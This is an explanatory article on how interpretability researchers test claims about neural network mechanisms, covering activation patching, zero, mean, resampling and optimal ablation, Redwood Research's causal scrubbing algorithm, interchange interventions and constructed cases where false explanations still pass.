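# Testing interpretability explanations by generating samples from them

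## What the test asks and the terms it needs

An interpretability explanation is a claim about how a neural network produces some behaviour. It names the parts of the network that matter and the job each part does, which implies that many other things don't matter. Researchers can test this by changing those other things, running the network again and checking whether the behaviour survives. The altered material is a sample generated from the explanation, and if the explanation is right, the network should respond to the sample as it does to the original. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes the procedure as "converting hypotheses into distributions over activations that should preserve behavior" and checking whether they do.

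### Networks, activations and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output by arithmetic. The input to a language model is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The arithmetic uses weights, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. The weights stay fixed after training. An activation is the set of numbers the network computes at some internal point while it processes one input, so it changes with the input.

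Most language models are transformers, which stack many layers of similar design. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

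h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 represents the input tokens. The sum is what makes swaps practical. A researcher can take out one head's term, put another in its place, and let all the later layers recompute from there.

A feature is a property that an activation encodes, such as the text being in French. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, so after A B C A B it predicts C. One attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds a trace of the B before it. A later head, the induction head, attends from the second B to the position with that trace and raises the score of the token there, which is C.

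That account of the induction circuit is a mechanistic explanation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of the field as intelligible algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network's low-level details. These simplifications need testing because any readable explanation of a network with billions of weights leaves nearly everything out, and the omissions may not be harmless.

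### The test in five steps

Suppose a small network takes two whole numbers and outputs whether their sum is odd or even. A researcher looks at one of its units and comes to believe the unit detects whether the first number is even.

1. *State the explanation.* The unit carries the parity of the first number, and the rest of the network uses nothing else from it.
2. *Derive what may change.* Any two even first numbers should be interchangeable at this unit.
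3. *Generate a sample.* Run the network on (46, 11) and record the unit's activation.
4. *Run the network on it.* Feed in (8, 3), but overwrite the unit's activation with the one recorded from 46.
5. *Compare.* The answer for (8, 3) should still be "odd", and the same should hold over many such swaps.

If the unit actually encodes something about size, and a later layer uses it, some of these swaps will change the answer. But if no later layer uses the unit, no swap will change the answer, so the researcher should also try a swap that the explanation predicts will change it. For example, inserting the activation from an odd number, such as 7, should flip the answer to "even".

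In language models, the same operation is usually called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation replacing the original. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. The choice of the other prompt determines which information the experiment can locate. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would change the language but keep the landmark, so it would locate information about the language instead. To confirm a whole circuit, they advise patching all the components outside it, using a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly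 computes.

### Where the samples come from

In both examples the sample is a swapped activation, a value that the network computed on another input. Swapping is appealing because every piece comes from a real activation, but the combination may be one that the network never produces naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives the patched point (r, r). This point lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, so no natural activation has both coordinates.

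Swapping also needs a suitable partner, and the dataset may not contain one. Redwood Research imagine a hypothesis about a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. The web probably contains only one such text, so there is nothing to swap it with.

A researcher can get around this by building the sample, either as an activation or as an input. A built activation is a list of numbers made by combining the features that the explanation names, for example by adding a direction for "even" to a direction for "large". A built input is made to have those features. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes how researchers studying curve detectors in an image network used synthetic images to relate a neuron's response to the orientation of a curve. A built input may look odd, but the network still computes every activation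 that follows from it. A built activation can be a state that no input would ever produce, in which case the network's response may be poor evidence of how it normally operates.

### Two meanings of "fooling the model"

Researchers sometimes say that a sample "fools" the model, which can mean two things. In the weaker sense, the model's output is unchanged or changes as the explanation predicts. In the stronger sense, the model's internal response at every layer also matches its response to a real sample. A claim about mechanism requires the stronger result, but most tests measure only the output.

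The gap matters because an activation outside the natural distribution can produce the expected answer through an unusual computation. Grant and colleagues divide departures from this distribution into harmless ones and ones they call pernicious. A departure v is harmless to a layer with weights W if Wv = 0, because adding v to an activation h then leaves the layer's computation unchanged, with W(h + v) = Wh. It is pernicious if it activates a pathway that stays inactive on natural inputs.

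Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models so that the pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, then counted how often an intervention succeeded only by activating them. One of the interventions was distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in activation space until swapping along it changes the answer. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the method trained on a model whose planted pathways drove individual neurons beyond their normal state, 81–100% of its successes got most of their margin from those pathways. On that task, measuring the patched activation's distance from its natural neighbours was worse than guessing at detecting wrong-mechanism successes.

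A better check held each later neuron to the range it shows in natural runs with the same output and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This worked well when the planted pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but poorly when only their combination was unnatural. It is less clear how common the problem is when no pathway has been planted. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, when a version of the search excluded the genuine signal, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task were suspicious.

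### What to put in place of a part that "doesn't matter"

Many explanations claim that whole parts of the network play no role in a behaviour. Ablation tests this claim by overwriting the part's activation with something uninformative and checking whether performance drops. Researchers disagree about what counts as uninformative. A(x) denotes the activation of a component on input x.

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | What later layers still receive |
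|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing from the component |
| Mean | The average of A over the dataset | A typical level with no variation |
| Resampling | A(x′), for a random other input x′ | Normal variation, unrelated to x |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | A fixed signal chosen to do the least harm |

Redwood Research argues for resampling by interpreting "this activation doesn't matter" to mean that the network doesn't need any information in the activation about the particular input, though it may need the activation to look normal. An activation from a random other input is a suitable replacement under this interpretation, because it looks normal but carries information about a different input. The stronger interpretation, that the network never uses the activation, would allow replacing it with enormous numbers, which would wreck almost any network.

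They object to zero and mean ablation partly because both take the network off-distribution in an unprincipled way. If the activations lie on a ring, their mean is in the empty middle, and zero may be far from the ring. Both methods can also shift measured performance for irrelevant reasons. Suppose a network that predicts quantities happens to give larger answers when an unimportant module is set to its mean. Mean ablation will make the module look useful on data where the network already guesses too high, and will appear to improve the network on data where it guesses too low.

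The remaining objection to using a constant is that it removes variation the network may depend on. Imagine a network with modules M1, M2 and M3 that was trained with dropout, a technique that switches parts off at random. It normally computes its answer from M1 and M2, but when dropout switches off M2, M3 takes over and does nearly as well. Suppose a researcher tests the false claim that M2 is irrelevant by setting its output to zero. This has the same effect as dropout, so M3 takes over, performance barely changes, and the claim passes the test. (Mean ablation gives the same result if M2's mean output is zero.) With resampling, M2 appears to be running normally, but its output carries information about the wrong input. M3 therefore stays off, performance drops, and the test correctly rejects the claim.

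Redwood Research call the example somewhat unrealistic, but trained language models do something similar. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect, and Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at roughly 70% of what was lost. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that compensation also occurs under resampling. In their worked example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct answer's logit, but resampling it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because later parts of the model make up the other 0.3.

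*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives a newer account that doesn't involve a backup switching on. It puts each intervention on a scale λ, where +1 is the component's normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. A later unit's contribution then follows a straight line, E = own + γλ. Where the slope γ is negative, the unit already opposed the component in the intact network, and ablation only removes that opposition. Of the 81 later directions examined in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and most of those slopes were negative. On this view, zero, mean and resampling ablation are all uncalibrated doses, and the dose under resampling depends on which input supplied the replacement.

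Resampling and mean ablation are also limited because they delete only the information that varies across the dataset, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. If every prompt is an English sentence, ablating a component that registers English leaves that information in place. A result showing that a component doesn't matter therefore means only that it doesn't matter for telling these inputs apart.

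The main alternative to resampling comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which measures how well a network could have done without a given component. Li and Janson replace the component with the constant a* that minimises the expected gap between the ablated network's outputs and the original ones. They argue for this by distinguishing two kinds of damage, both of which resampling causes. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm from inserting false information, which can lead later layers to process the input as if it were another one.

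In a toy model where a component's value has variance σ² and is simply added to the output, replacing that value with its mean gives an expected squared error of σ². Replacing it with an independent draw gives 2σ², and the extra σ² is due entirely to spoofing.

Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower expected loss than the optimal constant, because the expected loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. They then measured the difference on GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, on the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 17.7% of the loss under resampling, 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation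 and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation.

This is a strong argument about measuring *how important* a component is, but a weaker one against using resampling to test an explanation. In the backup module example, the search for the best constant can settle on zero, which activates M3 and makes M2 appear to hardly matter. That result correctly measures how well the network could do without M2, but not whether the intact network uses it. If an explanation claims that the network ignores the information in some component, false information there should do no harm. Damage from spoofing is therefore evidence against that claim, even though it exaggerates the component's importance.

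### What a pass and a fail mean

If the explanation implies that certain swaps won't lower the network's performance, but they do, then the explanation is wrong in some respect, or at least incomplete. The flaw may be small, such as a minor pathway that the researcher left out. Since every explanation of a real network is approximate, it matters how much performance drops as well as whether it drops.

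A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it only means the test did not refute the explanation. Suppose that in the dataset for the parity network, every even first number is above 100 and every odd one is below. A unit that detects numbers above 100 would then pass every test for an even-number detector. Redwood Research say their method cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. They also class explanations as defeasible, meaning that a later argument can overturn one that looked good.

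Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, give this a general form. Take two components with outputs a and b, where A feeds B and normally b = ma + c. Patching A lets B recompute, so the network stays on the line b = ma + c. Patching B leaves a at its original value a₀. An experimenter who patches one component at a time therefore only ever visits two lines. Now take any explanation that fits the results and add to its predictions a multiple of

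g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c).

This term is zero on both lines, so the altered explanation fits every measurement as well as the original does, but it predicts something different when both components change together. For explanations that are polynomials of degree three or less, such measurements leave 30.0% of the dimensions undetermined with two components and 71.4% with five.

Real networks are messier than the idealised line. In the GPT-2 and Qwen runs that Kadu and colleagues examined, patching one component at a time always detected the interaction g, but only weakly. In 171 of 185 runs, the mean-square signal from g was more than ten times as large when they patched both components at once. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation when the test makes many of the permitted swaps together, and causal scrubbing makes all of them.

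## How causal scrubbing turns an explanation into samples

In causal scrubbing, a researcher writes the explanation in a fixed format and an algorithm works out the swaps, so the researcher doesn't have to design the ablations by hand. The method produces a single score for the whole explanation. One of its developers at Redwood Research later guessed in a comment that nothing simpler would have worked, because he saw no way to get such a score without applying all the interventions at once.

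### Writing the explanation as a graph

The behaviour to explain is the average of some function f over a dataset D. Usually f is the network's loss, and each data point includes the correct label. A hypothesis about the behaviour is a triple, h = (G, I, c):

- G is the network's computational graph. Its nodes are calculations, and its edges show which results feed into which. It has to give the same value as f on every input in the dataset.
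- I is the interpretation, a second graph whose nodes compute the features that the explanation names.
- c is the correspondence, which pairs each node of I with its own node of G. Wherever one node feeds another in I, there must be a matching edge in G.

Redwood Research's running example is a small network whose inputs are three numbers and a true-or-false label, (z₁, z₂, z₃, y). The activations A, B and C can each depend on all three numbers. A fourth activation, D, depends on A, B and C, and the loss compares D with y. According to the hypothesis, A represents whether z₁ is above 3, B represents whether z₂ is above 3, and D represents whether at least one of z₁ and z₂ is above 3. So I has nodes A′, B′ and D′, which c pairs with A, B and D. Nothing in I corresponds to C, so C is unimportant under this hypothesis. It also implies that z₂ and z₃ are unimportant to A, and that z₁ and z₃ are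 unimportant to B.

The interpretation doesn't have to agree with the labels. If the label is sometimes false when one of the numbers is above 3, the hypothesis implies that the network gets those cases wrong, and the test can check that too.

The correspondence pairs nodes but doesn't specify how their values match, such as which activation of A stands for "above 3". Causal scrubbing therefore tests a weaker claim, that if two inputs give A′ the same value, their activations at A are interchangeable. This means the researcher doesn't have to work out how the network encodes each feature.

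The researcher can also choose any graph G that computes f on the dataset. If two later parts of the network use a head's output differently, they can duplicate the head and give each copy its own role. If a feature supposedly occupies only some directions of an activation, they can split the activation into those directions and the rest, then treat the rest as unimportant. If a formula φ supposedly predicts an activation from the input x, they can rewrite the activation as φ(x) plus an error term and treat only φ(x) as important.

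The same freedom allows useless rewrites. A lookup table computes the same function as the network, and if the network's loss is zero on every input in the dataset, the constant zero does too. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this freedom "one of the biggest theoretical problems" with the approach.

### The swaps a hypothesis permits

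Suppose the network is processing (5, 6, 7) and the dataset also contains (8, 0, 4), both with the label "true". The first number is above 3 in both, so A′ is true for both. If the hypothesis is right, the activation of A on (8, 0, 4) can replace its activation on (5, 6, 7) without harm. D's activations are interchangeable too, since each input has a number above 3 in the first two places. B's activations are not, because the second number is above 3 only in (5, 6, 7). Causal scrubbing never makes a swap like that, because it would change a value in the interpretation.

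Unimportant values don't need to be matched in this way. The second and third numbers should not affect A, so A can receive those two from any input in the dataset. The same is true of the first and third numbers at B, and of everything that goes into C. All these replacements can be made at once, each using a different input.

The algorithm makes as many of both kinds of swap as the hypothesis allows. It works backwards from the output:

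1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and start at the output node.
2. For each important node that feeds the current one, draw a new input that gives that node's partner in I the same value as the reference input does. Use it as the reference for that node and repeat the procedure there.
3. For the unimportant nodes that feed the current one, draw one random input, run the network on it and take their activations.
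4. On reaching the input, return the reference. Then compute each activation from what came back, until the output is ready.

Here is how one run might go, starting from the reference (5, 6, 7).

| Part of the network | Requirement on the new input | Input drawn | What the run uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | First or second number above 3 | (8, 0, 4) | The reference for A and B |
| A, important part | First number above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (4, 1, 9) | 4 |
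| A, the rest | None | (9, 2, 5) | 2 and 5 |
| B, important part | Second number not above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (2, 3, 6) | 3 |
| B, the rest | None | (7, 8, 1) | 7 and 1 |
| C | None | (1, 7, 2) | The activation of C |

A now computes its activation from (4, 2, 5), B from (7, 3, 1) and C from (1, 7, 2). The hypothesis implies that D is still "true", because 4 is above 3. The run keeps only the label of the original input (5, 6, 7) and the fact that at least one of its first two numbers exceeds 3. If A instead responds to the sum of the three numbers, some such runs will give A the wrong value, and the average loss will rise.

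### Copying the graph into a tree

In that run, A received 4 as the first number while B received 7. This can't happen in an ordinary forward pass, where both receive the same first number. Redwood Research therefore imagines a "treeified" version of the network, with a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. Swapping an activation then amounts to changing the copies of the input upstream of it.

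Copying also makes it possible to mix more inputs than the original graph allows. For example, a network's input might feed P and Q, with P also feeding Q and both feeding the output. The activations of P and Q fully determine the output, so swapping activations on this graph can mix at most two inputs. But three paths lead from the input to the output, one through P, one through Q, and one through P and then Q. The tree has a separate copy of the input for each path, so the copy of P that feeds the output can use one input, the copy of P that feeds Q can use another, and Q can receive a third directly.

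In practice, the recursion follows one path at a time and never builds the tree. Redwood Research tested hypotheses about a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. A single run testing the most detailed hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs: four for each of two attention heads, 42 for a third head (one for each position in the sequence), and one for everything else.

The hypothesis doesn't specify how many random inputs the unimportant activations should come from. Suppose two unimportant activations feed one node and two more feed another. A researcher could take all four from one random input, use one input for each pair, or use a different input for each activation. Redwood Research considers all three reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses. By default, it uses one random input for each node that receives unimportant activations. Sampling every unimportant activation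 separately would make the result depend on how finely the researcher divided the graph. It would also destroy correlations that the network may need to function, even though the researcher didn't mean to claim they are unimportant.

### The score

Averaging f over many of these runs gives the scrubbed expectation, E_scrubbed(h, D). The test compares it with the ordinary average, E[f(x)] for x drawn from D. If the hypothesis is accurate, the two should be about equal.

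A raw difference in loss is hard to interpret, so Redwood Research rescale it:

loss recovered = 100% × (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_intact)

L_intact is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is the scrubbed expectation, and L_shuffled is the loss after randomly shuffling which label goes with which output. The intact network scores 100%, and the empty hypothesis that the network's outputs have nothing to do with its inputs scores 0%. If the intact loss is 0.2, the shuffled loss is 1.2 and the scrubbed loss is 0.4, the explanation recovers 80%. The score can go above 100% or below 0%, and Redwood Research warn that it is not very meaningful as a fraction.

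That warning matters because the shuffled loss is higher than the loss from giving every label equal probability. Suppose a classifier always gives 99% probability to the correct one of two equally common labels. Its loss is about 0.01. Shuffling the labels means it gives 99% to the wrong label half the time, which raises the loss to about 2.31. Giving each label 50% every time would produce a loss of only 0.69, which scores 70% on this scale. A scrubbed network could therefore recover 70% of the loss even if its outputs carried no information about the correct label, as long as it gave both labels 50%. The score is still useful for comparing explanations of the same network on the same data, where the endpoints stay fixed.

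Causal scrubbing compares averages, so a swap that helps on one input can offset a swap that hurts on another. Redwood Research chose averages because matching the full pattern of outputs would also require explaining the noise in the network's behaviour. Even a randomly initialised network, which does nothing interesting, has a detailed pattern of outputs. A researcher who cares about individual outputs can choose an f that measures them, such as the distance between the network's answer and a particular target function.

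### Why the samples are as random as possible

A scrubbing run draws one input for each copy in the tree, so for n copies, causal scrubbing defines a probability distribution over lists of n inputs, (x₁, …, xₙ). Redwood Research proves that this distribution has the maximum entropy consistent with the hypothesis. Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw is, so roughly, the samples are as random as they can be without contradicting the explanation.

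The exact statement applies to hypotheses in which every node of G has a partner in I. A researcher can always arrange this by giving each unimportant node a partner with a constant value, so that any input matches.

When one real input fills all n copies, the feature values arriving at each node of I have a certain joint distribution. Scrubbing must leave that distribution unchanged.

*Theorem.* The scrubbed distribution has strictly higher entropy than any other distribution over lists of n inputs that satisfies this constraint.

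The constraint holds at the output because the algorithm draws its reference input directly from D. For a node that feeds the output, the algorithm finds the node's feature value on that reference, then draws an input with the same value. This new input also follows D, because each value turns up as often as it does in D and every matching input is equally likely. The same argument applies at every later step of the recursion, so each node receives the values it would have on some ordinary input, though different nodes may use different inputs.

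The proof of the theorem cuts across the tree near the output and moves the cut towards the inputs, one node at a time. Suppose the cut passes through the output y of some node, along with other wires whose values are z. Moving it past that node replaces y with the values v that enter the node. Since v determines y, Chan and colleagues can write the new entropy as

H(v, z) = H(v) + H(y, z) − H(y) − MI(v; z | y),

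where H is entropy and MI(v; z | y) is the information that v and z share once y is known. The constraint fixes H(v) and H(y), and H(y, z) is already as large as possible from the previous step. The last term can't be negative, so the total is largest when that term is zero. Scrubbing makes it zero, because the algorithm chooses v by looking only at y and ignores everything else on the cut. There can be only one such maximum, since entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear.

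In a variant of the running example, suppose the first two numbers are always equal in the dataset, and are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7. In real data, the first number as A receives it and the second as B receives it form a pair with 8 equally likely values, or 3 bits of entropy. Under the hypothesis, all that matters is whether each number is above 3. Since either both or neither are above 3 in real data, scrubbing has to preserve that pattern. But it doesn't keep the numbers equal, so A might receive 4 while B receives 7. This gives 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 equally likely pairs, or 5 bits. If the network relies on the two numbers being equal, which the hypothesis leaves out, it can no longer do so on the scrubbed samples.

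The theorem explains why causal scrubbing counts as a generative test. From the output backwards, the interpretation is a recipe for producing data: draw an answer, then draw feature values that lead to that answer, then draw inputs with those features. The samples have all the structure that the explanation names and as little other structure as possible. If they were less random, they would retain correlations that the explanation leaves out, and an incomplete explanation could get credit for them. If they were more random, they would break relationships that the explanation includes, and a correct explanation could fail. (Removing a correlation can also improve a network's performance, which is one way for false explanations to pass.)

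### Interchange interventions

Interchange interventions, a slightly older approach, include swaps that should change the answer, which causal scrubbing never makes. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces interchange interventions to work from 2020 on how transformers handle word meaning and negation when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

An interchange intervention starts with a base input and one or more source inputs. The researcher runs the network on the base, but overwrites certain activations with their values on the sources. The researcher then runs the explanation on the base, with the corresponding variables set to their values on the sources. The two outputs should match. Some researchers use the term for any activation patch, but the test depends on making the swap in both the network and the explanation.

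Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about shapes. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. In the explanation, the variables Y₁ and Y₂ represent whether the first and second pairs match, and the output is whether Y₁ and Y₂ are the same. In the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair doesn't match. Replacing the base's Y₁ with the source's makes both variables false, so the explanation's answer changes to "true". If four particular neurons in the network encode Y₁, then running the network on the base while overwriting those neurons with their values on the source should also change its answer to "true".

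Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the two outputs agree:

IIA = P(network's output after the swap = explanation's output after the same swap).

If the base and the source are always the same input, this test only checks whether the network and the explanation give the same output. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which makes 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one variable, and 531,441 for swapping both from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to carry out the explanation, and its outputs matched the explanation's on every combination. A trained network is unlikely to keep each variable in its own neurons, so they also define a version of the test that rotates the activations into new coordinates, makes the swap there and rotates them back.

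Geiger and colleagues point out that the main difference between causal scrubbing and interchange interventions is that scrubbing uses the interpretation only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it. This lets scrubbing accept some explanations that interchange interventions reject. For example, an interpretation could have a node for every node of the network, each storing everything it receives. Two inputs agree at such a node only if the node receives the same information from both, so swaps remove no information and the explanation recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything. Interchange interventions reject it because it outputs a record of the input instead of an answer.

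Causal scrubbing is stricter in other cases because it works on the tree. In a graph like the one with P and Q, some faults appear only when values from three inputs are combined at the output, and interchange interventions on the original graph can't produce that combination. Early versions of interchange interventions were weaker still because they changed only one variable of the explanation at a time. If a network computes the same thing in five places and takes a majority vote, changing one of the five never affects the result, so an explanation can assign different jobs to the five copies and still pass. Later versions can change several copies together, which exposes the error.

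### Locally consistent abstractions

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions both evaluate an explanation by the final output, so an explanation can pass even if it includes a mechanism the network doesn't have, provided the mechanism has no effect on the output. In an extreme case, a network gives the same answer to every input, and the explanation describes an elaborate calculation whose result is discarded. No swap changes the network's output or the explanation's, so the explanation passes both tests.

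Locally consistent abstractions avoid this by checking each step of the computation separately. They need what causal scrubbing does without: an explicit map τ for each node, which translates the network's activation into a value in the explanation. The test is whether computing and then translating gives the same result as translating and then computing. If g_D is the network's calculation of D from the activations a, b and c, the condition at D is

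τ_D(g_D(a, b, c)) = τ_A(a) or τ_B(b).

The researcher doesn't have to supply the maps, because an optimiser can search for ones that work. τ must leave the output value unchanged, because otherwise it could map everything to a constant and the explanation would pass trivially. If the activations don't contain the values that the explanation assigns to them, no map can recover those values, and the test rejects the imaginary mechanism above.

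Local checks are more lenient in other ways. Suppose a network computes an answer twice and averages the two results, but the explanation mentions only one of them. On ordinary inputs the two results are equal, so their average equals the one in the explanation, and every local check passes. Causal scrubbing would resample the unmentioned copy, which would change the average and lower performance. Interchange interventions would also catch the omission, because overwriting only the mentioned copy would move the average just halfway to the new value.

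The methods also treat small errors differently. The local test adds up the errors made at each step, whereas the output-based tests measure their effect on the output, and an early error can grow before it gets there. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, a chaotic system, to 64 bits of precision, and the explanation describes the same simulation to 32 bits. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local test measures very little error. But after enough steps the two simulations end up in completely different states, so the explanation fails both output-based tests.

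| Method | What it changes | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | The network only, in ways that leave every value in the explanation the same | The network's average score before and after |
| Interchange interventions | Matching parts of the network and the explanation | The two outputs, swap by swap |
| Locally consistent abstractions | At most the activations entering one node | Each node's translated activation and the explanation's value for it |

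Interchange interventions and locally consistent abstractions are both simplified versions of causal abstraction, a stricter standard that requires every variable to agree after every intervention. An explanation that meets this standard passes both simpler tests, but an explanation can pass both without meeting the standard.

How much an explicit map adds depends on which maps are allowed. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses a network that computes 1/x₀ where the explanation has x₀, which is always positive. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish the two, because inputs with the same x₀ also have the same 1/x₀, so the swap changes nothing. A test that requires linear maps rejects the explanation on any dataset with more than four different inputs, because no straight line passes through more than two points of the curve 1/x. A test that allowed any map would accept it,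 because taking the reciprocal converts one value to the other. The linear test isn't obviously better here, since x₀ and 1/x₀ carry the same information. The difference matters only if the explanation is also supposed to describe the network's arithmetic.

### What the method costs and what data it needs

Causal scrubbing can be very slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls it impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses, because a branching graph can have exponentially many paths and each one needs part of a forward pass. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. A path from input to output can go through or skip each of these 24 blocks, so there are 2²⁴ paths, or about 16.8 million. If an explanation gave every block and every connection a role, the algorithm would need to follow all these paths for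 a single sample. Real explanations are much smaller, and the algorithm stops branching at unimportant nodes, but the running time still rises steeply as an explanation becomes more detailed.

One way to save time is to test simpler hypotheses. The automated method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* removes a connection unless doing so makes the hypothesis much worse by causal scrubbing's criterion. Each test is quick because it considers only whether connections matter, not what information they carry. Following a random sample of the tree's paths also saves time, but may make the test less strict. A single interchange intervention or local check takes time proportional to the size of the graph. However, there are exponentially many combinations of variables to choose from for interchange interventions, and the maps for local checks can be hard to find. In the worst case, finding a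 map is as hard as breaking a cryptographic function.

Causal scrubbing also requires a dataset with enough matching inputs. An input with a rare combination of features may have no match except itself, in which case the swap changes nothing. A shortage of matching inputs therefore makes the test easier to pass. If every input matches only itself, the result is the same as for the interpretation that stores everything.

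Continuous features are especially prone to this. If an activation supposedly encodes the exact proportion of opening brackets in a long text, few other texts will have the same proportion. Causal scrubbing doesn't allow swapping in a text with nearly the same proportion, though that would be natural. Redwood Research acknowledge that requiring exact matches is inconsistent with accepting explanations that preserve performance only roughly. They have experimented with a generalised version in which the hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap, but problems remain, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

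A partial remedy is to split the activation into the formula's prediction, φ(x), and an error term. The test can then keep the prediction and replace the error with the error from any other input, and this swap requires no matching. If the formula is poor, the errors will be large and carry information the network uses, so performance will drop.

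## Constructed cases in which false explanations pass

When an explanation of a trained network passes a test, researchers usually have no independent way to check whether it is true. So they build small systems whose mechanism they know, propose false explanations on purpose, and see which ones the test rejects. Causal scrubbing works on any computational graph, so a false explanation that passes on a hand-built graph could have a counterpart in a trained network, although the hand-built graph doesn't show how often such counterparts occur.

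### A case where scrubbing works

Suppose a graph adds four digits, each drawn at random from 0 to 9, in the order ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. The label is the correct sum and the loss is the squared error, so the intact graph has a loss of 0. The digits can go into that formula in 24 orders, each of which is a hypothesis about how the graph computes the sum.

The hypothesis ((x₀ + x₂) + x₁) + x₃ implies that the node for the first addition carries x₀ + x₂, so scrubbing can replace that node's activation with its value on any input that has the same x₀ + x₂. The node actually carries x₀ + x₁, which the swap doesn't preserve. Redrawing x₁ adds 16.5 to the expected squared error, and redrawing x₀ while holding x₀ + x₂ fixed adds 8.25, so this swap alone produces a loss of 24.75. The theoretical loss from shuffling the labels is 66, and the measured loss was 68.2.

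Across all 24 hypotheses, with 10,000 samples for each, the scrubbed loss was higher when the hypothesis got more of the additions wrong. Exchanging x₀ and x₁ left the loss at about zero, as it should, because x₀ + x₁ = x₁ + x₀, while other changes raised it.

This graph makes no mistakes, and every step that a hypothesis gets wrong affects the answer. False explanations start to pass when either condition fails.

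### Different methods with the same outputs

Two functions are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input in the domain, even if they compute it differently. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, use different steps but always produce the same sorted list. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between extensionally equivalent accounts of a part of the model that an explanation treats as a single node.

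Suppose a graph takes two digits from 1 to 9, computes their reciprocals and outputs whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁. An explanation with a single node, x₀ > x₁, covers the whole calculation and has a scrubbed loss of 0. In a sense it should pass, because the graph does compute whether x₀ is greater than x₁. But a reader will probably take "it checks whether x₀ > x₁" as a description of the method, and that description leaves out the reciprocals. The omission matters outside the original domain. For x₀ = −2 and x₁ = 3, the graph outputs "true" because −1/2 < 1/3, but −2 > 3 is false.

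Making explanations more specific rules out some of these false ones. An explanation that breaks quicksort into steps and matches each step to its own part of the network will fail scrubbing on a network that uses mergesort. More specificity doesn't help with the reciprocals, because scrubbing can't distinguish x₀ from 1/x₀ even when each number has its own node.

Specific explanations also tend to score worse, which gives researchers a reason to avoid them. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and used interchange interventions to test several hypotheses at each layer. The hypothesis that a layer represents the complete sum was perfectly accurate at all 12 layers. Choosing by score would favor this hypothesis, although it explains the least. The researchers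 call it trivial because it shows only that the swapped part of the layer carries enough information to determine the answer. More specific hypotheses did worse. The three numbers were separately represented up to layer 4, but the hypotheses that a layer represents a partial sum, such as X + Y, were only partly accurate over most of the later layers.

Their solution is to combine several simple models, each covering the inputs it describes well, and to report how many inputs the combination explains at a given level of accuracy. The researcher still has to choose the level. Redwood Research have no settled way to reward specific explanations either. They tentatively suggest limiting how much a hypothesis can reduce the entropy of the samples, which would penalise a hypothesis that passes by keeping nearly everything fixed.

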